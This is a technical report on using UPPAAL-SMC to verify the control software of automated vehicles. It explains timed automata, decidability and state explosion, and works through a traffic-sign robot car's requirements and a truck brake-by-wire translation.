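# Statistical model checking of autonomous-vehicle control software in UPPAAL-SMC: queries, requirement encoding and limits

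## The tool, the method and an example vehicle

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to meet a requirement. An engineer writes a formal model of the system, a program simulates the model many times with random delays and choices, and a statistical calculation turns the count of successes and failures into a probability or a verdict. UPPAAL-SMC applies this technique to systems in which timing matters. It is part of UPPAAL, an environment for modelling and verifying real-time systems that Uppsala University in Sweden and Aalborg University in Denmark develop together. Researchers have used the technique in areas such as biology, energy systems and aircraft. This report covers its use on the control software of automated vehicles, where the right command can still cause an accident if it comes too late.

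### What control software does

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical automated vehicle as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and other sensors collect raw data. A perception module detects objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, and a planning module chooses the vehicle's path. The control layer converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also assigns speed regulation and stability to this layer. In a small vehicle, one program may handle both planning and control, deciding that the car should stop and commanding the wheels to slow down.

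Not every vehicle in 2026 has such a chain. In end-to-end driving, developers train a model on the whole task, from sensor data to driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez cite Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, in which a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. The term is loose, though. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, also apply it to systems that output a series of waypoints or a trajectory, and a vehicle still needs a controller to follow a trajectory. The method in this report is easiest to apply to controllers with explicit states and rules, because these translate fairly directly into the models that UPPAAL-SMC simulates.

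### Model checking and timed automata

Engineers traditionally look for faults in a controller by testing, which means running the real system on chosen cases and watching what happens. In *Uppaal SMC Tutorial*, David, Larsen and colleagues (2015) contrast this with model checking, a mathematical approach that can guarantee that a design has no bugs. The engineer supplies a model of the system and a requirement in a logical notation, and the model checker explores every state that the model can reach. In the notation of UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries*, A[] safe means that the condition "safe" holds in every state on every path. The guarantee covers only the model, so the check will miss any fault that the engineer left out of it.

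The usual model for a system that depends on time is the timed automaton, a state machine with clocks. A small braking automaton, for example, has two locations (discrete states), Braking and Stopped, and one clock, x. It starts in Braking with x at 0, and x grows at the same rate as time.

- Braking has an invariant, x ≤ 60. The automaton may remain in Braking only while this is true.
- One edge leads from Braking to Stopped, with a guard, x ≥ 40. The automaton may take the edge only when this is true.

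Together the two conditions mean that the car stops between 40 and 60 time units after it starts to brake, but they don't fix the exact moment. The model's state therefore consists of both the location and the clock value, for instance "Braking, x = 31.7". It changes either when time passes or when the automaton takes the edge. In one possible run, the automaton spends 47.3 time units in Braking, then takes the edge to Stopped and stays there.

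Suppose the requirement is that the car must never still be braking after 60 units. An exhaustive check confirms that this holds on every path. If the engineer tightens the limit to 50 units, the requirement fails because some runs leave Braking at 55 or 58. The checker cannot try clock values one at a time, since there are infinitely many, so it works with ranges of values, which it stores as constraints.

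Realistic models differ from this one mainly in size. An edge can reset a clock to zero, so in a fuller model the edge into Braking would reset x so that it times each braking from zero. Engineers also model a system as several automata, one for each component, that run side by side and interact through shared variables and synchronisation channels. A signal on a channel lets one automaton trigger an edge in another, as a sign reader might do with a controller.

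### From every run to a sample of runs

The failed check shows that the car can miss the 50-unit limit, but not how often it does. Working that out requires probabilities, so UPPAAL-SMC attaches a probability distribution to every delay and every choice. By default, a delay with an upper limit gets a uniform distribution, so the braking car is equally likely to stop at any moment between 40 and 60 units, and half of all runs meet the 50-unit limit.

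Simple arithmetic gives the answer here, but usually not in a model with many interacting automata, where the tool uses simulation instead. As Bulychev, David and colleagues (2012) explain in *UPPAAL-SMC*, the tool generates a finite number of random runs and checks whether each one meets the requirement. Each run is like a toss of a biased coin, and the tool uses ordinary statistics to estimate the probability that a run meets the requirement. If 507 out of 1,000 braking runs stopped in time, the estimate would be 0.507, with a margin of error that shrinks as the number of runs grows.

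Bulychev and colleagues place statistical model checking between testing and formal verification. Like testing, it covers only a sample of what the system might do, but the sample comes from a formal model, and the requirement can be a precise statement about a whole run, such as reaching a certain state several times within a time limit. No number of simulations gives 100% confidence, although the user can set a limit on the probability of a wrong answer. But simulation takes far less memory and time than an exhaustive check.

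One of their illustrations shows what probabilities add to best-case and worst-case times. Two players, Axel and Alex, must each drive in three nails with a shared hammer. Axel starts fast and tires, while Alex does roughly the opposite. Both take 59 seconds at best and 150 seconds at worst, but with random delays and unlimited time, Axel wins with a probability of 59%.

The basic query for a safety requirement looks like this:

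Pr[≤T]([] safe)

The query estimates the probability that a random run satisfies "safe" at every moment from the start until model time T, when the run ends. The symbol [] means "always". For the braking car, "safe" could stand for "not still in Braking when x is above 50". With T = 100, the true probability is one half. With T = 45, it is 1, even though the car is no safer, because every run ends before the condition can fail.

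Replacing [] with <> changes "always" to "eventually". UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Statistical Queries* gives the example of a train that should reach a crossing within 100 time units. David and colleagues ran this query on a model in which several trains approach a single-track bridge at different average rates. The tool returned a probability between 0.50 and 0.60 for the train with the lowest rate, and between 0.90 and 1 for one with a much higher rate. It returns an interval because it estimates the probability from a sample. A user who needs only a verdict can add a threshold, such as ≥ 0.95, and the tool tests whether the probability reaches it.

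### Releases of the tool

UPPAAL is much older than its statistical engine. Berhmann, David and colleagues, in *Developing UPPAAL over 15 years*, date the first version to 1995. The statistical engine arrived in version 4.1.4, a development snapshot of 11 July 2011, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*. (UPPAAL's own list of features has it starting with 4.1.19, which came out three years later.)

Later snapshots added features that matter for vehicle models. Version 4.1.8 (February 2012) introduced differential equations, which let a model describe quantities such as speed or energy, and a query for plotting values along simulated runs. Version 4.1.19 (July 2014) added hybrid clocks. The statistical engine uses these clocks but the exhaustive checker ignores them, so the two engines can treat the same model differently.

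Version 5.0.0 followed on 21 June 2023. It combines exhaustive checking, statistical checking, automatic controller construction and learning-based optimisation in one program. In late November 2026 it was still the latest full release, and UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses* page also offered a development snapshot, 5.1.0-beta6. The same page lists 4.0 as the current stable version, apparently a leftover from earlier years. The tool is free for academic use at degree-granting institutions. Companies, national research agencies and private users need a commercial licence.

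### A car that reads traffic signs

The running example comes from *Model-based Verification and Validation of an Autonomous Vehicle System* by Kang, Mu and colleagues (2018), who first presented the work in a conference paper, *Verification and Validation of a Cyber-Physical System in the Automotive Domain* (2017). The vehicle is a small Arduino robot car with a camera, a lithium battery and four wheels, each with its own motor. It is a worked example for a verification method, not a road vehicle or a current product. It is useful here because Kang and colleagues list all 51 requirements and print the queries for them, so a reader can follow a requirement from an English sentence to a verdict.

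The car recognises eight signs: go straight, turn left, turn right, stop, maximum speed limits of 100 and 120, and minimum speed limits of 70 and 80. Four kinds of component convert a sign into a movement.

The camera delivers images at regular intervals. The sign recognition component separates the brightness of each image from its colour, uses the red part of the colour information to find the outline of a sign, and compares this outline with stored templates. If a template is similar enough, the component reports the best match as a code from 0 to 5. These six codes cover eight signs because the two maximum limits share one code and the two minimum limits share another, and a separate variable stores the limit itself.

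The controller is a state chart with four main states: straight, turn left, turn right and stop. Within "straight", the car may be speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. The controller reads the sign code and the current wheel speeds, then sets four yes-or-no signals for speeding up or slowing down the left and right wheels. Each of the four wheels has a speed calculator that works out its new speed from these signals and sends it back to the controller.

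If the car detects a stop sign while speeding up, the controller moves to its braking state and switches on the "slow down" signals for both sides, and the calculators reduce all four wheel speeds to zero. To turn left, the controller slows the left wheels at speeds of 70 or more and speeds up the right wheels at speeds below 70. Kang and colleagues give these speeds in metres per second, which would make 70 about 250 km/h. That is not credible for a robot of this size, so the speeds are best read as numbers inside the model. For the statistical checks, they replaced the stream of real signs with a random generator.

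The requirements fall into three groups.

| Numbers | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R1–R36 | Functional | R34: after a stop sign, all four wheels reach speed 0 within 1,200 ms |
| R37–R45 | Energy | R42: stopping the car takes between 1 and 1,000 joules from the battery |
| R46–R51 | Timing | R49: the camera takes an image every 700 ms, give or take 100 ms |

Both the functional and the timing group contain time limits. Most functional requirements are simple rules of the form "if the car sees this sign in this state, it does that", but R32 to R36 set time limits for whole manoeuvres, such as 800 to 1,500 ms for a turn. Timing requirements R46 to R51 concern the components and the data that pass between them. For example, R46 requires sign recognition to take between 200 and 400 ms, and R48 requires the sign code and the four wheel speeds to all reach the controller within 40 ms of one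 another.

One time unit in the published queries is 20 ms, because each run lasts 3,000 units, which Kang and colleagues equate with 60 seconds. This matches the clock limits in the queries, where the 2,400 ms that R32 allows for speeding up appears as 120 and the 1,500 ms that R36 allows for a right turn appears as 75. The 60 units in the braking automaton above are therefore 1,200 ms, the limit in R34. Kang and colleagues chose this coarser unit because checks of the timed requirements were taking too long.

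The requirement numbers are specific to this study. *Probabilistic Analysis of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Systems* (2018) also uses a traffic-sign vehicle, but its requirements and timings differ. Its R27 to R31 forbid pairs of events from happening at the same time, whereas in Kang and colleagues' list R27 to R29 cover keeping to speed limits and R30 and R31 cover wheel speeds in a turn.

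## When an exhaustive check gives no answer

An exhaustive check is the better choice whenever it finishes, because its result covers every run of the model. For the traffic-sign car, it often did not finish. Kang and colleagues obtained exact results for rules such as "if the car sees a stop sign while speeding up, it brakes", but none for the time limits on whole manoeuvres. When a check gives no answer, an engineer needs to know why before turning to simulation, because a smaller model or a larger computer fixes only some of these failures.

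### Undecided, "maybe satisfied" and undecidable

People often call all of these results "undecidable", but only one of them deserves the name.

A check is undecided when the tool reaches a time or memory limit before it produces a verdict. This result is not evidence for or against the requirement. The same check might finish with more time, more memory or a simpler model.

To save memory, UPPAAL can store an approximation of the reachable states. An over-approximation contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones, while an under-approximation omits some reachable states. According to UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements*, the verifier may return "maybe satisfied" under either option, when the approximation prevents it from determining whether the property holds.

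Suppose that in some location a clock x can lie between 0 and 10 or between 40 and 60, and the tool merges these ranges into one from 0 to 60. This over-approximation is enough to prove that x never exceeds 70, but it can't settle whether x can be 30, because the merged range includes 30 even though no run reaches it. With under-approximation, any violation found is real, but finding none doesn't prove that none exists. A result of "maybe satisfied" therefore means that the check was inconclusive, and it doesn't indicate how likely the property is to hold. Repeating the check with the exact representation can settle the question if there is enough memory.

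A class of problems is undecidable when no algorithm, however much memory it has, can give the right answer for every problem in the class. A search may still give an answer for a particular model, either by finding a bad state or by running out of new states to explore, but the engineer has no guarantee that the search will end.

### State explosion

Most undecided checks result from state explosion, in which the number of states multiplies with each added component. Suppose each of the car's four wheel speeds is a whole number from 0 to 120. The speeds alone have 121⁴ combinations, about 214 million, and the six sign codes raise the total to almost 1.3 billion, not counting the controller's own states. Many of these combinations never occur, since both wheels on one side receive the same signals, but the checker has to explore the model to determine which ones do.

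Clocks, with their infinitely many values, add a difficulty of their own. Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, dealt with this by dividing the values into a finite number of regions. For each clock x, let c be the largest constant with which the model compares it. Two sets of clock values belong to the same region if they agree on three points:

- the whole-number part of each clock, or the fact that the clock is above its c;
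- which clocks are exactly at a whole number;
- the order of the clocks' fractional parts.

The last two points apply only to clocks that have not passed their c. The order matters because the clock with the largest fractional part will reach a whole number next, which may make a guard true or false. All values in a region allow the same sequences of transitions, so the checker can treat the region as a single state.

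If X is the set of clocks and |X| their number, the number of regions is at most

|X|! · 2^|X| · ∏(2c + 2)

where the product has one factor for each clock. A clock can be at one of the c + 1 whole numbers from 0 to c, in one of the c gaps between them, or above c, which makes 2c + 2 possibilities. The terms in front allow for the possible orders of the fractional parts, including ties. For three clocks with a maximum constant of 3,000, the length of one run in the traffic-sign study, the bound is

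3! · 2³ · 6,002³ = 48 · 6,002³ ≈ 1.04 × 10¹³

At one byte per region, that is about 10 terabytes for each combination of locations and variables.

The bound on the number of regions is loose. Alur and Dill's example with two clocks and maximum constants of 2 and 1 has 28 regions, while the formula allows 192. But the number of regions still grows with the constants as well as with the number of clocks. For three clocks, the 2,400 ms limit for speeding up (R32) gives a bound of about 5.3 × 10¹² if the model counts in milliseconds. In the published unit of 20 ms, the limit becomes 120 and the bound falls to about 680 million. The larger unit reduces the model's time resolution, so the 40 ms window in R48 is only two units wide.

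### Why zones usually do better

UPPAAL stores ranges of clock values, called zones, instead of listing regions. Each constraint in a zone limits a single clock or the difference between two clocks. In the braking automaton, the location Braking covers 121 regions (61 whole numbers and the 60 gaps between them), but the single zone 0 ≤ x ≤ 60 contains them all. A zone over three clocks fits in a four-by-four table of limits, however large the constants are.

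*Timed Automata*, by Bengtsson and Yi, describes a lamp that one press turns on dimly and a quick second press makes bright. The lamp's zone graph has 8 states, and its region graph has over 50. However, a search over zones may never end. In another of the paper's automata, one clock resets every 10 units while a second keeps growing, so each round produces a new zone. The solution is to ignore a clock's exact value once the clock has passed the largest constant in the model, because no guard depends on that value any more.

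With such methods, the main problem is often the number of control states (combinations of locations and discrete variables) rather than the clocks. In *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022) report that the number of zones per control state was usually small in their experiments. They mention robot models with only three clocks whose larger versions the checker still could not handle.

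When two events are independent, tools for untimed models can save work by exploring only one order of them. In a timed model, the two orders may leave the clocks in different relations to each other, so this shortcut does not carry over directly. Bouyer and colleagues therefore recommend having several kinds of checker available. One alternative is nuXmv, which represents large discrete state spaces as logical formulas. It can be a better match for a controller with few clocks and many variables, and is worth trying before giving up on an exact answer.

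### Which questions have an algorithm

An exact check of an ordinary timed automaton can always finish in principle, because the automaton has a finite number of regions. Alur and Dill proved that an algorithm can decide whether a timed automaton has any accepting run. The same construction decides reachability, which is whether some run arrives at a given location. It can therefore check a safety requirement, which holds if no run reaches an unsafe state. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve them with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the model, but the known methods may need exponential time. Zones help with typical models but do not improve this worst case.

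An exhaustive check can also give no answer because of the form of the question. An engineer might draw the specification as a second timed automaton and ask whether the controller ever behaves in a way that the specification does not allow. It follows from another of Alur and Dill's results that this question is undecidable in general, although Bengtsson and Yi note that it becomes decidable when the specification is deterministic. Engineers usually avoid the problem by adding an observer automaton, which monitors the controller's events and enters a fail location when it detects a violation. The check is then an ordinary reachability question. Kang and colleagues use the query A[] ¬(STA.fail), where STA is the observer.

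An exhaustive check is no longer guaranteed to give an answer once a clock in the model can pause. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that reachability is undecidable for timed automata with a single stopwatch, a clock that can stop and later resume from the same value. Cassez and Larsen showed in *The Impressive Power of Stopwatches* that automata with stopwatches can reproduce any timed behaviour of a linear hybrid automaton, a much richer model in which variables change at different rates.

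Vehicle software can require stopwatches. R46 limits the execution time of sign recognition, which should exclude time when another task has interrupted the component. Kang and colleagues' observer for execution times therefore holds its clock at rate 0 during an interruption. Hybrid clocks for energy are more general because their rates can take many values. Bulychev and colleagues state that the models UPPAAL-SMC accepts are as expressive as linear hybrid automata, so reachability is undecidable for them in general.

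A reachability question that is undecidable for runs of unlimited duration can become decidable when it covers only runs up to some time T. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) discusses a class of models for which this is true, in which every variable's rate is never negative and lies in a fixed range. A meter for battery consumption only counts upwards, so it could fit this class if the engineer gave each driving mode a fixed range of consumption rates. The published car model does not fit because its consumption rate is a coefficient multiplied by the wheel speed. A given tool may also be unable to solve a decidable problem. UPPAAL's exhaustive checker, for example, ignores hybrid clocks.

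### Exact probabilities

David and colleagues state that it is undecidable in general whether a random run satisfies a property with a probability of at least p. In a footnote, they make an exception for stochastic timed automata "with 0 or 1 clocks and with p being 0 or 1". An earlier survey by Bulychev and colleagues made the exception for models with 0 or 1 clocks, with no condition on p. The later, narrower wording is safer to rely on. The difference does not affect the traffic-sign car, whose model has several clocks and whose usual threshold is 0.95.

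Even a probability threshold of 1 is weaker than an exhaustive check. The braking car can stop at exactly 50 time units, but the probability that it stops at any one exact moment is zero. A requirement that forbids stopping at exactly 50 therefore fails the exhaustive check but holds with probability 1.

Simulation avoids undecidability by dropping the requirement for an exact answer. The tool only has to check a finite number of runs, each of which ends at the bound T.

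### The car's undecided requirements

Kang and colleagues first tried Simulink Design Verifier, a tool that proves or disproves properties of block-diagram models. It found that all the functional requirements that do not involve time (R1 to R25, R30 and R31) were valid, although R16 passed only after a repair. As first written, R16 required the car to brake and stop if it detected a stop sign during a turn. In a turn, the wheels on the two sides have different speeds but brake with the same deceleration, so one side stops before the other. In the repaired version, the car finishes the turn before it stops.

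The same tool gave no verdict on R32 to R36, the time limits for speeding up, slowing down, stopping and turning, within the 50 minutes that Kang and colleagues allowed for each. A probable reason is that most of the simpler rules relate one time step to the next, whereas a manoeuvre extends over many steps. The limit itself was somewhat arbitrary. R31 took about 49 minutes, so a limit of 45 would have made it undecided too. (The formula printed for R31 is also the left-turn formula of R30, although R31 concerns right turns. This may be a copying error, but an exact verdict applies only to the formula that the tool received.)

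Kang and colleagues could not check the energy and timing requirements, R37 to R51, in Simulink Design Verifier, whatever the time limit. They found that the tool lacked the blocks they needed to detect when a signal arrives and did not support the random elements in their energy model. The problem may have been partly the notation, since *Formal Specification & Analysis of Autonomous Systems in PrCCSL/Simulink Design Verifier* (2018) takes a similar vehicle and writes its timing constraints in a dedicated language, PrCCSL, for analysis with the same tool.

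Ordinary UPPAAL produced no verdicts on the non-functional requirements because the checks took too much time and memory. A smaller model might have made the timing requirements checkable, but it might not have been enough for the energy requirements, because the consumption rates follow differential equations and no general algorithm is guaranteed to finish for such models.

In their table of results, Kang and colleagues mark R32 as undecided even with simulation in UPPAAL-SMC, but in the text they count R30 to R36 among the requirements that are valid with probability 0.95. The table lists about 1,168 MB of memory in use for R32, compared with about 31 MB for R33, the matching requirement for slowing down, which is marked as valid. This difference suggests that the check of R32 had difficulty, so "undecided" is the better reading. A statistical check avoids storing the state space, but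 it still has to simulate the runs, and that can take too long.

### What an exact check can still cover

The discrete mode logic is the natural place to start. Whether a stop sign leads to braking depends on the current mode and the sign code, and perhaps on a comparison between a speed and a limit. So the engineer can leave out image processing, the battery and random delays, and let signs arrive in any order. The checker then covers every sequence of signs, including those a random generator would rarely produce.

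Abstraction can let an exhaustive check cover more of the controller. The car's controller compares speeds only with 0, 70, 80, 100 and 120, so for speeds up to 120 a model needs five ranges: 0, 1–69, 70–79, 80–100 and 101–120. With one range for each side of the car, the 214 million speed combinations shrink to 25. The abstract model must allow every change of range that the detailed model allows, and it will usually allow others too. If a mode rule holds in the abstract model, it also holds in the detailed one. If it fails, the engineer has to replay the failing run in the detailed model, because the abstraction may have caused the failure.

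This abstraction cannot verify deadlines such as stopping within 1,200 ms, because it allows a speed in the range 1–69 to stay there indefinitely. The braking automaton can verify this deadline because it replaces all four wheel speeds with one location and a range of stopping times. The difficult part is then showing that the real car always stops within that range.

A model can also be small because it covers only the present situation. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, built a model checker into the code of a low-powered robot. The robot takes a snapshot of its immediate surroundings, reduces it to the obstacles that matter, and searches the resulting model for a sequence of manoeuvres that avoids them. In earlier work with a standard checker, verification took around 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and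 passing messages brought the total delay to about 3 seconds. The plans depend on obstacles staying still, the robot moving accurately to within a tolerance, and sensor noise staying within a known limit.

UPPAAL Stratego, a branch of UPPAAL, can also construct a controller that is safe by design. It treats control as a game in which the controller's opponent is its surroundings. In *Safe and Optimal Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), Larsen, Mikučionis and Taankvist applied it to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. The controller chooses the rear car's acceleration, and the opponent chooses the front car's. A controller's strategy is safe if the gap never falls below a minimum, whatever the front car does.

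To find such a strategy, the tool has to identify states in which no violation has occurred yet but one can no longer be prevented. In a simplified case, the front car is standing still, the minimum allowed gap is 5 m, and the following car approaches at 6 m/s. Every second, the following car chooses to brake at 2 m/s², accelerate at 2 m/s², or hold its speed. It needs 9 m to stop from 6 m/s, so any gap below 14 m is too short. At a gap of 20 m, holding speed for one second leaves exactly 14 m, which is safe. Accelerating for one second leaves 13 m at a speed of 8 m/s, from which the car needs 16 m to stop. The safe strategy at 20 m therefore permits braking and holding but forbids accelerating.

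Exact analysis of the game rules out dangerous choices but often leaves several safe ones, and Stratego can use statistical simulation to learn which of these works best. In the cruise-control study, the aim was to keep the gap small without giving up safety. The safety guarantee holds for the simplified game. It applies to a car only if the car brakes at least as well as assumed in the game, and if rounding distances and speeds to whole numbers hides no dangerous case.

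### Dividing the requirements

These possibilities suggest choosing the check according to the requirement. An exhaustive check is appropriate if a single violation is unacceptable and a model with discrete states and ordinary clocks can express the requirement. A statistical check is appropriate if the requirement is about a probability or an average, or if it depends on a quantity whose rate varies. If a single violation is unacceptable and the physics matters too, both are appropriate, with the exhaustive check run on an abstraction that includes every behaviour of the detailed model and the statistical check run on the detailed model.

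For the traffic-sign car, the division would look like this:

| Requirements | Check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R1–R25, R30, R31 | Exhaustive | They concern modes and comparisons of speed |
| R26–R29 | Exhaustive for the speed limit itself, statistical for the published queries | Kang and colleagues' queries compare two probabilities |
| R32–R36 | Both | The deadlines depend on how the wheel speeds change |
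| R37–R45 | Statistical | Energy consumption has a varying rate |
| R46–R51 | Exhaustive if no clock pauses, otherwise statistical | Ordinary clocks can measure delays and periods |

It is often useful to run a few simulations before an exhaustive check, because a single failing run proves that the model can violate a requirement. Both UPPAAL-SMC and Simulink Design Verifier found the fault in R16. Passing runs, however, don't prove that the model always meets the requirement. If the exhaustive check of a requirement ends undecided, the engineer should record that result and its time or memory limit next to the statistical verdict.

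## Turning the controller and its surroundings into a random model

UPPAAL-SMC's default distributions are assumptions about the vehicle, such as that the braking car's stopping time is uniformly distributed, and the estimated probability depends on them. The model also needs assumptions about the car's surroundings, such as which traffic sign comes next.

### How the tool generates a run

David, Larsen and colleagues, in *Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata*, defined the rules. A run is a series of races between the components of the model:

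1. Each component draws a delay independently of the others. If its location has a time limit, the delay is uniform between the earliest moment at which the component can act and that limit. If there is no limit, the delay is exponential, with a rate that the engineer chooses.
2. The component with the shortest delay acts first, and the model's clocks advance by that delay.
3. If this component has several edges available, it takes one at random. The edges are equally likely unless the engineer gives them weights.
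4. Other components react to any signal on that edge, and the next race begins.

An exponential delay with rate λ lasts 1/λ time units on average and ends within t time units with probability 1 − e^(−λt). With a rate of ½, the average is 2 units, but about 14% of delays last longer than 4, and there is no maximum. An exponential delay is therefore a poor model of a component with a guaranteed deadline.

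For a race with numbers, suppose that a sign reader reports within 1 time unit and a speed calculator within 2, both with uniform delays. If the sign reader draws a delay of t, the speed calculator is slower with probability 1 − t/2. Averaging over all values of t gives

P(sign reader first) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t/2) dt = 0.75

In one run, the sign reader might draw a delay of 0.6 and the speed calculator 1.5. The sign reader acts first, leaving the speed calculator 0.9 units to wait. Alternatively, the tool could draw a new delay for the speed calculator, uniform over the 1.4 units left before its limit. Over many runs, both methods give the same probabilities. David, Larsen and colleagues explain in *Statistical Model Checking in Uppaal* that the tool keeps old draws where it can to save computation.

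The figure of 0.75 depends on having two independent components. David and colleagues also merged the same pair into a single automaton that allows the same sequences and times. The merged automaton draws one delay and picks one of two equally likely edges, so the probability falls to 0.50. If the pair stays separate but the slower component has an exponential delay with rate ½, the probability that both act in the right order within 2 time units is about 0.41. Merging automata to make a model smaller may therefore change the answer to a statistical query without changing the answer to an exhaustive one.

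The probability distribution of a delay matters as much as its limits. In the tutorial by David and colleagues, one automaton has three consecutive stages, each lasting 2 to 4 units. The total delay lies between 6 and 12 units, but it exceeds 11 in only one run in 48. With a single uniform delay from 6 to 12, it would exceed 11 in one run in six. For the traffic-sign car, R46 allows sign recognition between 200 and 400 ms. A single uniform delay over that range makes times near 400 ms as likely as times near 300 ms, and only measurements can show whether that is realistic.

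UPPAAL-SMC allows only broadcast signals, which a component sends without waiting for a receiver. If the controller is in a location with no edge for a signal, it misses the signal and the run continues. In ordinary UPPAAL models, many channels connect one sender to one receiver, and the sender waits until the receiver is ready. Anyone who converts such a model should therefore check what happens if each signal arrives when the controller is not ready for it, such as a new sign code in the middle of a turn.

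### From the car's design to a network of automata

Kang and colleagues began with a description of the car in EAST-ADL, a language that represents automotive electronics as functions connected through ports. They used the modelling tool MetaEdit+ to export this architecture to Simulink as eight blocks: the camera, sign recognition, the controller, an energy calculator and four speed calculators. The export contained only the structure, so they added the behaviour in Simulink and its state-chart extension, Stateflow, and then built matching automata in UPPAAL.

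| Part of the car | Simulink and Stateflow | UPPAAL-SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A video file, split into images | An automaton that supplies images |
| Sign recognition | Image-processing blocks | An automaton that calls C code, and another that draws signs at random |
| Controller | One chart with four main states | Five automata |
| Speed calculators | Blocks that add up acceleration over time | Automata with differential equations |

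The controller needs five automata because its chart has states inside states and a timed automaton does not. The top automaton, Controller, has a location for each of the four main states, and each of these states has its own automaton for the detail. Only one of the four detail automata is active at a time, while the others wait in their initial locations.

If a stop sign appears while the car is speeding up, Controller moves from "straight" to "stop" and uses channels to coordinate the change. The Straight automaton returns to its initial location, and the Stop automaton takes over. *Statistical analysis of energy aware real time automotive systems* (2016) also flattens a nested chart in roughly this way, for a fault-tolerant fuel controller.

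For sign recognition, Kang and colleagues used Simulink Coder to generate C code from the image-processing blocks, modified the code, and placed it in a function that the automaton calls. The automaton waits in Idle until image data arrives, runs the function, updates the sign code and the speed limits, and returns to Idle. Its Read and Write locations are "committed", meaning the automaton must leave them before any time passes, so nothing can interrupt the component while it copies data in or out.

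The speed calculators are continuous. A wheel's speed v rises, falls or stays constant according to the controller's signals, so for a left wheel the equation has the form

v′ = a · (increaseL − decreaseL)

where v′ is the rate of change of v, a is the size of the acceleration, and each signal is 0 or 1. If only decreaseL is on, the speed falls at the rate a.

To follow such equations during a run, UPPAAL-SMC adds a hidden component to the race, as David and colleagues describe. Its delay is always the same small step, and it usually wins. Each time it wins, it updates the rates of all the clocks and the race resumes. The calculation (Euler's method) treats every rate as constant during a step. This is accurate for a wheel with constant acceleration, but it introduces an error for anything whose rate depends on the changing speed, such as energy use. The engineer can test for this error by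 halving the step and checking that the results barely change.

### Random signs in place of a camera

The generated C code still needs images, and a video contains only the signs that someone filmed. Kang and colleagues also built an automaton with eight weighted edges, one for each sign, to expose the controller to many different sequences of signs.

| Sign | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 0 | 0.3 |
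| Maximum speed 100 or 120 | 1 | 0.1 each |
| Minimum speed 70 or 80 | 2 | 0.1 each |
| Turn right | 3 | 0.1 |
| Turn left | 4 | 0.1 |
| Stop | 5 | 0.1 |

The weights add up to 1, so each is also a probability. Kang and colleagues do not derive them from road data, and this mix of signs would be unusual on a test track. But it makes turns and stops common enough to appear in short runs.

If the automaton draws one sign per image and images arrive every 700 ms, a 60-second run contains about 86 signs, including 8 or 9 stop signs. A turn sign directly followed by a stop sign, the case that exposed the fault in R16, occurs 1.7 times per run on average, but about one run in six does not contain it. A typical run includes about two-thirds of the 64 possible pairs of consecutive signs, but at most 84 of the 512 possible sequences of three. Kang and colleagues' statement that the 60-second bound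 covers most sequences of signs is therefore fair for pairs but not for sequences of three.

The weights determine which sign occurs, not how often the car misreads one. Whatever the automaton draws is both the sign on the road and the code that the controller receives, so the car in this model never overlooks a stop sign or mistakes a limit of 100 for one of 120. This fits the requirements, most of which begin with "when the vehicle detects" a sign, but it means that the results concern the controller's reaction to a code and not the quality of the camera.

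Each draw is also independent of the one before. A real sign usually stays in view for several images, and the cause of a misreading, such as low sun, rain or a sticker on the sign, usually lasts as long. Suppose a recogniser misses a stop sign in 10% of images and the car has three chances to see it. If the errors are independent, the car misses it all three times in 0.1% of cases, but if glare spoils all three images together, the figure could be close to 10%. A model with the right error rate per image can therefore underestimate the rate of complete failures by a factor of almost 100.

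UPPAAL-SMC can represent such errors. David and colleagues note that a weight may be an expression that depends on the model's current state. An engineer could therefore make these changes:

- Store the real sign and the reported sign in separate variables, and keep the real sign unchanged for as long as it would be in view.
- Add a small automaton for visibility that moves between "clear" and "glare", with delays that match how long each condition lasts.
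- Give the edges for a correct reading, a wrong reading and a missed sign different weights in each condition.
- Rewrite the requirement so that it refers to the real sign.

If the model is meant to include glare that spoils several images in a row, the weight for a missed sign must be high while the glare lasts. A constant weight of 10% would make the errors independent again. The numbers have to come from tests of the recogniser on recorded drives, and these tests need to measure how long errors last as well as how many there are.

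### Automated translation

Kang and colleagues combined export tools with a good deal of manual work, which is manageable for eight blocks, but an industrial model may have thousands. In *Analyzing Industrial Simulink Models by Statistical Model Checking*, Filipovikj, Mahmud and colleagues automated most of the translation with a tool called SIMPPAAL. They applied it to Volvo Group Trucks Technology's prototype of a brake-by-wire system, in which no mechanical part connects the pedal to the brakes.

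SIMPPAAL first removes blocks that only organise the diagram or route signals, then turns each remaining block into an automaton. A block that works at fixed intervals gets a clock that triggers its calculation exactly once per interval. A continuous block repeats its calculation after random, exponentially distributed delays, and a higher rate brings it closer to continuous behaviour. This randomness is part of the approximation and does not represent uncertainty about the vehicle. An engineer therefore has to rule out the rate as the cause of a spread in the results before reading it as a spread in real braking times.

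The order of calculation is also difficult to preserve, because Simulink runs blocks due at the same instant in a fixed sequence, whereas automata in a network race each other. SIMPPAAL reads the sequence from Simulink's debugger, extends it to nested blocks, and uses the resulting order to stagger the automata's starting times.

| | Kang and colleagues | Filipovikj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
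| System | Small traffic-sign car | Prototype truck brakes |
| Size of the Simulink model | 8 top-level blocks | 320 blocks |
| Controller or calculation | Five automata for one chart | 143 automata, one per computational block |
| Continuous behaviour | Differential equations | Repeated calculation at random intervals |
| Manual work | Most of the behaviour | 6 of 143 calculation routines |
| Evidence that the models agree | Simulations side by side | Simulations of each block, program proofs and a partial proof of the translation |

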